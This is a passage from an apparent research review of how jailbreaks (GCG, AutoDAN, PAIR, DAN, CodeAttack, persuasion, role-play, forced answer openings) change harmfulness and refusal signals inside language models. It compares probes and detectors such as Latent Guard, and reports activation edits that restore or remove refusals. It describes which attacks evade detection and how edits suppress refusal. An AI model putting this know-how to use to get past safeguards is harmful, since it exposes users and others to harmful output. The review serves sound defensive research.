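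Lin and colleagues then tested whether the movement helps an attack succeed. They gave GCG and AutoDAN a new objective that rewarded movement towards the harmless centre. GCG's success rate rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2 7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2 13B. The effect on AutoDAN was small or negative for most models, which Lin and colleagues attribute to AutoDAN's reliance on random search.

The GCG result suggests that moving toward the harmless centre helps jailbreaks succeed, at least in the Llama models, but it isn't sufficient. On Llama-2 7B, the failed prompts from the modified GCG had moved 64% of the way to that centre, farther than the successful prompts from ordinary GCG.

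### Readings at every layer

Measuring only at a late layer could miss a harmfulness signal that is present earlier, so *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later revised as *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), trained probes at every layer. It studied five models (two sizes of Llama-2, two of Vicuna, and Llama-3 8B) under seven attacks. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Training and testing used 400 samples from a dataset that paired AdvBench requests with safe versions written by GPT-4.

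On Llama-2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on ordinary prompts from around the tenth layer onwards. When He and colleagues applied them to jailbreaks, most attacks looked safe in roughly the first ten layers, but these readings deserve less weight because the probes had not yet reached full accuracy. At the end of the network, requests disguised as code or placed inside nested scenarios still looked safe, whereas those from AutoDAN and PAIR looked harmful. Whether an attack appears to hide the harm can therefore depend on the layer.

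The two papers also connect these readings to particular attention heads, which are separate units within a layer's attention step. For each head, they compared its contribution to starting the answer with a refusing word such as "Sorry" and with an accepting word such as "Sure". A few heads had most of the effect. On Llama-2 7B, one head in layer 21 mainly promoted refusal and one in layer 26 mainly promoted acceptance.

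He and colleagues report a strong correlation between how safe the probe rates a jailbreak and how far the jailbreak shifts the activity of these heads. The two measures aren't independent, which makes the correlation less surprising, because the researchers chose the refusing and accepting words by translating the probe's own direction into vocabulary. The correlation shows that the probe detects something closely connected to the model's first word, but it can't establish that the probe detects harm.

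### An early result on the other side

The 2023 paper *Representation Engineering* seems to contradict this. According to Ball and colleagues, it found that Vicuna's hidden states still accurately distinguished harmful from harmless instructions when effective jailbreaks were present. They note that it tested only one model and two types of jailbreak, so they extended the comparison to more of both.

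The results are compatible. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness score of harmful requests from 0.8 to 0.5, while harmless requests in the same jailbreak score 0.1. The score has fallen, as Ball and colleagues found, but a classifier with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 could still separate the two groups perfectly. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that a jailbreak has hidden the harm.

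### Closeness may only reflect acceptance

Zhao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Their measurements suggest that hidden states at the last template token group mainly by whether the model refuses. If so, a successful jailbreak will look like a harmless prompt there simply because the model is about to answer both. Undisguised harmful requests that their models accepted also looked like harmless prompts at that token.

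How much this affects each study depends on where it took its readings:

| Study | Token | Layers | Exposure to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Closing tag after the request | Mainly the middle layer | High, with one partial check |
| Lin and colleagues | Last input token | Last layer | Probably high |
| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | All layers | High, judging by the probes' vocabulary |

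In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues explain that the position they call the last instruction token corresponds to the tag that marks the end of the instruction. That tag belongs to the chat template, so they did not measure at the last token of the instruction itself, where Zhao and colleagues would look for harm. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction may therefore be largely a refusal direction. That would explain the experiment with the shortened jailbreak vectors more simply, because removing the refusal part of a vector would make it worse at restoring refusals.

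They knew that Arditi and colleagues had already linked this position to refusal. As a check, they built a second direction by averaging hidden states over all the tokens of the instruction, which should give refusal less weight. The jailbreaks still lowered the similarity, though by less than with the first direction in every model except MPT 7B. This is the best evidence in these three studies that jailbreaks reduce something besides refusal. It isn't decisive, because they changed only how they built the direction and still compared jailbreaks at the end of the instruction. We would also expect smaller drops if part of the original effect came from refusal.

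Lin and colleagues don't specify whether their last input token comes before or after the closing template tokens. Either way, they used the last layer, which is so close to the output that prompts whose answers begin the same way should have similar hidden states there, regardless of what the model represents about harm. For the same reason, their modified attack, which rewards a suffix for moving the prompt towards the harmless centre, could work by weakening the harmfulness signal or by making an accepting answer more likely.

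He and colleagues translated their probes' directions into words on Llama-2 7B, which gives the strongest clue to what the directions represent. For two of the three types of probe, the safe end gave "Sure" and "certain" and the harmful end gave "cannot", along with "Sorry" for one of them. The researchers take this as confirmation that the directions represent safety. But the words are about accepting and refusing rather than danger, so they fit a refusal direction at least as well.

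The objection means that readings taken after the request can't show on their own whether the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak. It doesn't prove that the signal survives. It may also be too strong, because Kwon's results suggest that the last token carries information about harm as well as refusal.

Moving the measurement to the last instruction token helps, but when an attack adds text after the request, that token belongs to the added text. A low harmfulness score there might mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it represents the harm most strongly a few tokens earlier, where the request ends. The cleanest test would measure both positions on successful and failed attempts, and include harmless requests with the same added text. When Zhao and colleagues measured both positions, some jailbreaks had a low refusal score and a high harmfulness score,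 a combination that measuring a single position would miss.

### Where the shifted states end up

A hidden state can move away from the harmful group without joining the harmless one. Lin and colleagues can't distinguish these outcomes because they measured only how far a state moved along the line between the two groups' centres, ignoring sideways movement. On Llama-2 7B, the two dimensions they kept accounted for only about half of the variation among ordinary prompts. Even along the line, successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts moved only about halfway to the harmless centre in the Llama models, so these models answered requests whose hidden states were still far from those of typical harmless prompts.

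Probes have a similar limitation. A two-class probe labels every hidden state either harmful or safe, even one that resembles neither class. A "safe" label shows which side of the boundary a state is on, but not how close it is to the hidden states of harmless prompts.

The jailbreak vectors suggest that much of the movement is in fact sideways. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness part from each vector, the vectors remained nearly as similar to each other as before. The geometry explains how this is possible. If two vectors have cosine similarity $c$ with each other, and $-a$ and $-b$ with the harmfulness direction, their similarity after removing that direction is

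$$c' = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

With illustrative values of $c = 0.6$ and $a = b = 0.4$, the similarity falls only to 0.52. In this example, 16% of each vector's squared length lies along the harmfulness direction, and the remaining parts of the two vectors are still fairly similar. Jailbreaks could therefore share a large shift that has little to do with making a prompt look harmless.

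Jailbreaks also differ in how they shift the hidden state. In the 2024 version, Ball and colleagues plotted the change that each jailbreak caused, and the changes formed a separate cluster for each type of attack. Even GCG prompts clustered together, although each had its own unreadable suffix. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every successful jailbreak moves the hidden state into the same region.

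In Llama-2 7B, He and colleagues identified an accepting attention head, which is normally activated by harmless prompts, and a refusing head, which is normally activated by harmful ones. In the scores below, 1 is a head's average activity on the prompts that normally activate it.

| Prompts | Accepting head | Refusing head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
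| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Disguised as code (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzzer) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Only the nested fiction looks much like a harmless prompt. With GCG and PAIR, both heads are fully active, which happens with neither ordinary harmful prompts nor ordinary harmless ones. With GPTFuzzer, both are fairly inactive. These figures show no suppression of the refusing head under GCG or PAIR on this model, although He and colleagues say in summary that every attack suppresses the refusing components and strengthens the accepting ones. GCG and PAIR seem to add a push towards answering that competes with an intact push towards refusing.

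These are average scores for two heads out of about a thousand, and both heads affect word choice more directly than they reflect harm, so the scores can't show where a jailbroken request lies in the full space of hidden states. But they do show that a model can begin to treat a request as answerable while keeping part of its usual reaction to harmful requests. If the harmfulness signal also changes only in part, a detector that checks how unusual a hidden state is might catch attacks that a harmful-or-safe probe would miss.

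## Which jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal, and which leave it intact?

Two studies measured both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal at the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes, persuasion, and jailbreak templates (ready-made texts, often with a persona, into which the attacker inserts a request). Chua and colleagues tested DAN (a persona attack), PAIR (the iterative rewriting attack), and CodeAttack (which disguises the request as a code-completion task). The attacks clearly differ in their effect on the harmfulness signal, but several results vary between models.

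| Attack type | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Study and models | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | Usually stays positive | Falls | Zhao and colleagues: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Ball and colleagues found lower scores across their jailbreaks, which included suffixes |
| Template | Stays positive on both Llama models | Falls | Zhao and colleagues: same models | Not positive for nearly half of the prompts on Qwen2 |
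| Persuasion | Negative for some prompts | – | Zhao and colleagues: same models | Positive for most prompts on Llama-3 and Qwen2 |
| Persona (DAN) | Stays high | Falls | Chua and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | Both signals moderate to high on Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Negative | Stays active | Chua and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | Inconsistent descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Code obfuscation | Close to benign prompts | Close to benign prompts | Chua and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | The two models agree |

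The dash means the study draws no separate conclusion. Forced answer openings don't need a row, because text placed after the prompt can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens. The harmfulness signal on the prompt is therefore the same as for the plain request.

### The harmfulness score as a detector

Zhao and colleagues report that, for suffixes and templates, the refusal score was generally negative and "in some cases" the harmfulness score stayed high. Results from their detector, Latent Guard, give a better idea of how many. Latent Guard computes the harmfulness score $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ from the centres of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and flags a request as harmful when the score is above zero. They ran it on jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so its detection rate is the share of successful attacks that left the score above zero.

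They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model of 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. These are the percentages of successful jailbreaks that each one caught:

| Attacked model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
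| Llama-3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 |

On all three models, at least 91% of successful suffix attacks kept a positive harmfulness score. The score is measured at the last instruction token, which in these attacks is the end of the suffix, so the signal usually stays above zero even after a string of near-gibberish.

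This doesn't necessarily contradict Ball and colleagues, because a score can fall and still be positive, and they measured at the closing tag. Chua and colleagues could have given a second measurement at the last instruction token, but they left out suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them.

The position of the request may have raised the template scores. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the template ends with the harmful request in its original words, so the last instruction token is the same as in the plain request. A template that put the request first and the persona afterwards might score lower.

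When Zhao and colleagues ran Latent Guard on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Llama-2 version wrongly flagged 64.7% of the safe ones, which is another reason for caution about its detection rates. A detector that flags so much would catch most jailbreaks even if they had considerably weakened the harmfulness signal. The Llama-3 version flagged only 16.5% of the safe messages, so its detection rates of 91% for suffixes and 100% for templates are better evidence that those attacks leave the signal intact.

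### The exception on Qwen2

Which jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal depends on the model. The Llama results suggest that suffixes and templates lower only the refusal signal, while persuasion lowers the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75.0% of persuasion attacks but only 53.5% of template attacks, so by this measure nearly half of the successful templates lowered the harmfulness signal.

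The cause is more likely to be in Qwen2's hidden states, or in the reference prompts that Latent Guard compares them with, than in the difficulty of the templates. Each model's test set contains only the attacks that worked on that model, so Qwen2's set could have contained harder templates. But judged by their text, Qwen2's template prompts were the easiest to recognise. Llama Guard 3, which uses only the text, caught 91.4% of them, compared with 76.0% for Llama-2 and 50.0% for Llama-3.

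Latent Guard's detection rate depends on its reference prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested it on an OpenAI moderation dataset of varied harmful text, much of it not phrased as a request. The Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of the text, depending on the category. After they added a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset to the reference set (about 50 in the case they describe), it caught between 83.3% and 94.7%. The model itself had not changed, so many of the low scores came from gaps in the reference set.

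However, this can't fully explain the template results. Before the extra examples, the Llama-3 version did about as badly as the Qwen2 version on the moderation dataset, catching 25.0% to 52.9%, yet it caught every template attack. Either templates affect Qwen2's representation of harm differently from Llama-3's, or the reference prompts work poorly for Qwen2 when the request is inside a template. Recomputing Qwen2's two centres with some templated prompts in each would help distinguish these possibilities.

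In the persona results from Chua and colleagues, DAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B kept a high harmfulness signal and lost the refusal signal, as the simple rule predicts. On the newer Qwen-2.5-7B, DAN prompts had moderate to high values on both signals and were fairly close to plain harmful requests. So one Qwen model appears to lose the harmfulness signal in many template attacks, while another keeps it in a persona attack and seems to keep part of the refusal signal as well. The studies used different prompts, scores and model versions, but we still can't assume that an attack that leaves the harmfulness signal intact on one model will do so on another.

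### Persuasion and rewriting

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, persuasion was the attack most likely to produce a negative harmfulness score, but the effect varied widely between models. Latent Guard missed 58.4% of successful persuasion prompts on Llama-2, 35.0% on Llama-3 and 25.0% on Qwen2. The Llama-2 figure is the most convincing evidence that persuasion lowers the harmfulness signal, because Latent Guard flags too much on that model with other data, yet still missed most of these prompts. Llama-3 and Qwen2 still represented most of the successful persuasion prompts as harmful.

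It is also unclear how many of the missed prompts were still harmful requests. Persuasion rewrites the whole request, and in the example from Zhao and colleagues, it becomes a request for a hypothetical discussion with a defensive purpose. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a vague, harmless reply to a softened request would count as a successful jailbreak. Some of the low scores may therefore be accurate because the rewriting made the prompts less harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 17.8% of the persuasion prompts, which is consistent with either well-disguised harmful requests or milder ones. Scoring the answers for harmful content would distinguish between these explanations.

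Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness signal but an active refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are well separated. The model appears to represent these prompts as less harmful than ordinary benign ones and to have some tendency to refuse them, but it still answers.

The negative harmfulness signal is present in nearly all layers and is strongest in the first few and the last few. Chua and colleagues attribute it to the style of the rewrites, which resemble educational or safety-minded text. The strong signal in the early layers supports this explanation and weakens the claim that the model has judged the request to be safe. A model can do little to interpret a long prompt in its first few layers, so a large effect there is probably a response to wording. The effect in the later layers could reflect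 a real change in how the model represents the request, or it could be the early effect carried forward through the residual stream.

The refusal half of the result conflicts with the paper's introduction. Chua and colleagues list as a finding there that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but PAIR does not suppress it. The abstract's claim that jailbreaks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction fits their data better.

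A model may comply while its refusal signal is active because something else outweighs that signal. The *JailbreakLens* measurements on Llama-2 7B suggest this, because PAIR activated the refusing and accepting heads together. A plot with one axis for harm and one for refusal doesn't show a separate signal that favours answering, so a prompt could fall midway along the refusal axis and still get an answer.

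Another possibility is that the refusal direction also captures some information about harm, which would fit Kwon's results. A PAIR prompt may end with innocent material, which would make the last instruction token look safe. The model could then draw on the harmful content again while it processes the template tokens. If so, a measurement at the last instruction token would miss harm that the model still detects. This is speculation, but measuring the harmfulness direction at several tokens of the same prompts would test it.

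The results for PAIR on Qwen-2.5-7B are hard to use because Chua and colleagues report moderate to high values on both signals in one part of their appendix and a negative harmfulness signal on both models in another. Both descriptions could be true if the sign changes between layers, but then the attack's classification would depend on the choice of layer.

### Code, ciphers and encodings

CodeAttack is the clearest case of a jailbreak that hides harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness signal for its prompts stayed near zero in every layer. On both models, its prompts overlapped with benign ones on both the harmfulness and refusal signals. CodeAttack is thus a real example of the obfuscated row in the two-axis illustration.

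PAIR was a more effective attack than CodeAttack, even though CodeAttack hid the harm so completely. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how fully each answer met the harmful request, then rescaled the average to a 0–1 scale. CodeAttack scored 0.350 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.417 on Qwen-2.5-7B, while PAIR scored 0.470 and 0.748. A disguise that removes the signs of harm may also make the request harder for the model to carry out.

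With any obfuscation attack, if the hidden state at the end of the prompt shows no harm, the model may have understood the request without representing it as harmful, or it may not yet have understood the request. The second case can be common even with simple encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its test models could decode ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. If a model can't read the request, we couldn't learn anything about safety from a low harmfulness signal. Base64 worked only occasionally on the larger models that could decode it, with about 21% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 18% from Qwen2.5-32B passing a fairly low threshold for harmful content.

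He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied models fine-tuned to understand new character-level ciphers. They applied probes that they had developed on the original models and never trained on the ciphers. The probes separated harmful from harmless exchanges with an AUC of about 0.99. So once a model can read a cipher, much the same internal signs of harm appear as for plain text.

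A ciphered prompt might still have a low harmfulness signal by itself, because the signs of harm these probes detected could have come mostly from the model's answer. The probes read the whole exchange, including the answer, and classify it as harmful only when several stretches of text support that. They were built for conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens.

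A low score can also mean that the harm lies along a different direction. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for household robots that sound innocent but are physically dangerous, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They computed one direction for these instructions and another for instructions with openly harmful wording. In Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the angle between the two mean-difference directions ranged from 49 to 68 degrees (cosine similarities of about 0.65 to 0.38). An existing detector that compares hidden states with stored examples of harmful text caught 9.6% to 19.3% of the physically dangerous instructions, while a probe trained on both kinds of instruction caught around 80%.

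Part of that success came from wording, since a classifier that saw only the words of the instructions caught 70.1% of the dangerous ones. In a second test, danger therefore depended on the combination of object and place, so that no single word revealed it. The word-based classifier did no better than chance on this test, while a probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUC of 0.718. The hidden states therefore contain some information about this kind of danger, though not much. These instructions are undisguised, so they aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, but they show that a standard harmfulness direction can miss a danger that the model partly represents.

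This comparison does not cover multi-turn attacks, because every attack that Zhao and colleagues or Chua and colleagues measured on the two signals arrives in a single message. In a multi-turn attack, the last instruction token would belong to the final message, which may look harmless, but the model can still attend to everything before it. It is hard to predict whether the harmfulness reading there would be low because the final message looks innocent or high because the earlier messages reveal the purpose.

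### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

If most jailbreaks worked by lowering the same refusal signal, a probe trained to predict the success of some attacks should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and recorded the hidden state at the final token of each prompt. Every request is harmful, so their probes predict whether an attempt will succeed rather than whether the request is harmful.

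The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two when tested on attack types they had seen in training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left one at a time out of training. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently better only for Ministral 8B, which the paper describes as a model without explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes could not find.

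The poor transfer seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that subtracting one attack's jailbreak vector could undo many other attacks. But it may have a simpler cause than separate mechanisms. Success rates differed greatly between attacks. On Ministral, for example, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe could therefore do well in training by recognising an attack's format and learning how often it works. It would then fail on an unfamiliar format even if all the attacks had the same effect inside the model.

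The probes can't be detecting format alone, though, because they could also be used to change behaviour. Kirch and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that contained no attack and edited their hidden states to make a probe predict success or failure. Editing one way made the models comply more often, and editing the other way made them comply less often. Edits guided by a small neural network had larger and more reliable effects than those guided by a linear probe. So what the probes learned from jailbreaks also applies to plain harmful requests, and part of it doesn't reduce to a single direction. Two attacks with the same harmfulness and refusal scores could still differ in ways that affect whether the model answers.

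## Why does a model comply with a request it still registers as harmful?

A model can refuse a harmful request only if information about the harm influences the start of its answer. Experiments that edit hidden states suggest that jailbreaks can prevent this in at least two ways. Role-play weakens the internal difference between harmful and benign requests just before the answer starts. A forced answer opening leaves the model's reaction to the prompt intact but supplies the words in which that reaction would normally appear. In both cases, researchers restored many of the refusals without changing the prompt's text.

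### Role-play weakens the difference before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They wrote four role-play texts, each with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and placed harmful requests inside them without disguising them. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the dataset. With role-play, the refusal rate averaged over the four texts was at most 10.4%.

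To measure what changed inside the models, the researchers wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful request. It kept the topic, grammatical form and type of output but dropped the harmful goal. They then computed the mean difference between the two kinds of request, once for the plain versions and once for the versions inside the role-play:

$$r = \mu^{\text{plain}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{plain}}_{\text{benign}} \qquad\qquad \delta = \mu^{\text{role-play}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{role-play}}_{\text{benign}}$$

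The score is the share of the plain difference that remains under role-play, measured along its original direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

They call this score harmfulness retention when they average hidden states over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they average over the template tokens just before the answer. They used only requests that the model refused without role-play, and separated those where role-play removed the refusal from those where the refusal survived. These are the averages over the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench requests:

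| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal survived | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Role-play removed all of Qwen3's refusals, so it has no scores for refusals that survived. In the other three models, retention was about as high when the model complied as when it refused, so the strength of the difference at the request doesn't explain whether the model complies. Transfer was low in both cases, but when the model complied it was only a third to a half as high as when it refused. A second set of requests, from HarmBench, gave the same pattern with somewhat higher scores.

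A low transfer score could mean that the difference has shrunk or now points in another direction. Both happened, but shrinkage was the more consistent sign of a lost refusal. Where role-play removed the refusal on AdvBench, the difference kept 88% to 99% of its length at the request but only 17% to 29% before the answer.

Part of this contrast is unavoidable because the closing instructions come after the request and can affect only the template tokens. The role-play's persona comes before the request and could have lowered retention, so the high retention scores are still informative about the persona's effect.

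Zhao and colleagues' objection to readings taken after the request also applies to the low transfer scores. The scores confirm that the refusal signal is weak but can't show what weakened it.

The difference between harmful and benign requests before the answer may have shrunk partly because the benign requests looked more harmful inside the role-play, and not only because the harmful ones looked less so. The role-play texts are about attacks and security threats, and the models often produced harmful material in response to them even when the request was benign. When benign requests were combined with the scenario and closing instructions of two of the texts, a language model acting as judge found harmful help in 32% to 43% of the answers.

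### The system message was different too

For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a system message, which is text placed before the user's turn, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The role-play prompts had no system message, so some of the change in the internal scores could come from removing it rather than from the role-play.

Even ordinary system messages can have a large effect on jailbreaks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks with and without five system messages, each describing a personality trait. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of these messages made the attack more successful. The largest increase was on Llama-2-7B, where one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%. A personality description probably changes a model's behaviour more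 than a generic sentence about being helpful does, so this result shows that the problem is real but not how large it was in the role-play study.

Gemma offers a partial check because its template does not accept system messages. Neither version of its prompts had one, and its scores still followed the pattern. In a separate behavioural experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the system message the same throughout, and role-play still cut the average refusal rate of three models from 78.0% to 4.4%. The system message therefore can't account for the change in behaviour, but the exact internal scores for Llama and Qwen remain uncertain.

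According to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary, *Knowing-but-Doing* by Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that models in role-play sometimes comply with harmful requests even when they acknowledge the safety risk in their generated reasoning. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to a model's hidden states, but when a model describes a risk and then complies, failure to detect the risk can't fully explain why it complied.

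### Editing hidden states restores refusals

To test whether the weakened difference matters for behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part back. They edited the template tokens that introduce the answer, at one layer, before the model generated anything:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r - \delta)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit restores the average difference that role-play had removed. In the best setting for each role-play text, it brought the refusal rate back to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, 76–100% on Gemma-2-9B, and 71–100% on Qwen2.5-7B. Results were less consistent on Qwen3-14B, where the edit raised the refusal rate on AdvBench requests by 99.2 percentage points for one role-play text and by 0.2 points for another.

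These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had used to compute them. We should therefore expect weaker results on new requests. The best strengths were between 1.5 and 3, so the successful edits added more than role-play had taken away.

The opposite edit made models comply with plain harmful requests. The researchers removed or reversed the part of the hidden state along $r$ before the answer. In the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then stopped refusing 89% to 97% of the requests they had refused before. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate on AdvBench fell by at most 6.4 percentage points at the one strength they tested. This model, the largest of the four, may have had other ways to produce a refusal, or it may have needed a stronger edit.

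These results don't show whether the edits restore the influence of the harmfulness signal or simply push the model towards refusing. On Llama-3.1-8B, both edits worked best in the tenth to twelfth layers, close to where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions most alike. An edit there could easily contain some of both directions.

Benign requests help distinguish the two explanations, because a general push towards refusing should affect them as well. The researchers tested this with related edits aimed at one component of the role-play at a time. For each component, they took the average hidden state of harmful prompts without it, subtracted the average with it, and added the result to the hidden states of new prompts that contained the component. The table gives the changes in percentage points for role-play without a persona, averaged over two role-play texts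 and two layers:

| Model | Component the edit counteracts | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scenario | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Closing instructions | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Scenario | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Closing instructions | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scenario | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Closing instructions | −10.9 | 0.0 |
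| Qwen3-14B | Scenario | −13.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Closing instructions | −35.0 | +6.9 |

The scenario edit made Gemma refuse almost everything, which looks like a general push toward refusal. The edit for the closing instructions on Llama and both edits on Qwen3 were much more selective. Whether an edit restores a response to harm or merely adds refusals therefore depends on the model and the component.

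Refusing benign requests also loses less useful help than it appears to, since many of the original answers were poor. With one role-play text, the judge rated only 9% of Gemma's answers to benign requests as useful. After the scenario edit, Gemma refused nearly all of these requests, but the judge rated 43% to 45% of its answers as useful because they offered safe help alongside the refusal.

### No single part of the role-play does the work

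The components had a much larger effect together than separately. On average, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 13.9% of plain requests. The rate rose to 17.7% with only the persona, 19.3% with only the scenario and 26.4% with only the closing instructions. It reached 65.8% with the scenario and closing instructions together, and 80.2% with all three components.

The judges marked about 16% of the answers in the extended, four-model version of this experiment as uncertain, so Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects under the least favourable assumptions about those labels. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions, or the closing instructions to the scenario, still increased harmful answers. Adding the persona could have increased or decreased them.

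In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with those the same heads produced without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. Inserting the scenario outputs into prompts without a scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the scenario also works through other parts of the model.

We know that the heads matter under this role-play text, but not what they detect. They may register whether the model has been told to act out an activity or to analyse it. Researchers tested this by moving the heads' outputs between prompts with the two kinds of instruction. This changed the results, but so did moving outputs between two wordings of the same instruction to analyse.

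### Forced openings bypass an intact reaction

A forced answer opening comes after the last template token, so it changes neither the harmfulness signal nor the refusal signal on the prompt. Strictly, then, it isn't a refusal-only jailbreak. The model is still set to refuse, but the attacker has already written the start of an answer where the refusal would have begun.

Kwon found that an agreeable three-word opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe applied to the prompt, compared with 0.055 for benign requests. Models from two other families also stopped refusing. The attack was less effective on larger models. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests, and Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 15%.

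The harm signal still had some influence when the opening was weaker. With a non-committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and these tended to have higher harm scores than the 29 it complied with (AUC between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer). The effect is modest and the sample is small, but the result suggests that the forced words compete with the harm signal and usually outweigh it.

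Kwon then tried several ways of bringing refusals back on Qwen2.5-1.5B while the forced opening stayed in place:

| Intervention | Refusals | Refusals with the control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – |
| Add the harm direction to the forced words and the answer | 48% | 14% (random directions) |
| Add the model's own average shift towards refusing, early in the answer | 74% | 0% (random direction) |
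| Stop the early answer from attending to the forced words | 24% | 1% (same amount of attention removed elsewhere) |

The harm direction clearly restored more refusals than the average random direction, and its advantage was about as large on requests that Kwon had not used to compute the direction. But it restored only some of the refusals. The 24 random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, and at least one of them restored more refusals than the harm direction did.

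Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the answer brought refusals back to 100%, whether the replacement was the average state for harmful prompts or the average for benign ones. The recovery therefore can't be attributed to information about harm. Any large disruption at that point can break the forced continuation and let the model return to refusing.

The position of the edit mattered more than its length. At the same strength per token, adding the harm direction over the first half of the response window restored 42% of refusals, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The window included the forced words, and the edit had to cover them to work. When Kwon edited only the tokens the model generated itself, at most 3% of refusals returned.

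Adding the harm direction only to the forced words and the answer made the model refuse 12% of benign requests under the same attack. Adding it to the prompt as well raised this to 40%, but raised refusals of harmful requests only from 48% to 58%. Presumably, the model registered benign requests as harmful only when the direction was added to the prompt.

### Ordinary text continuation explains most of the effect

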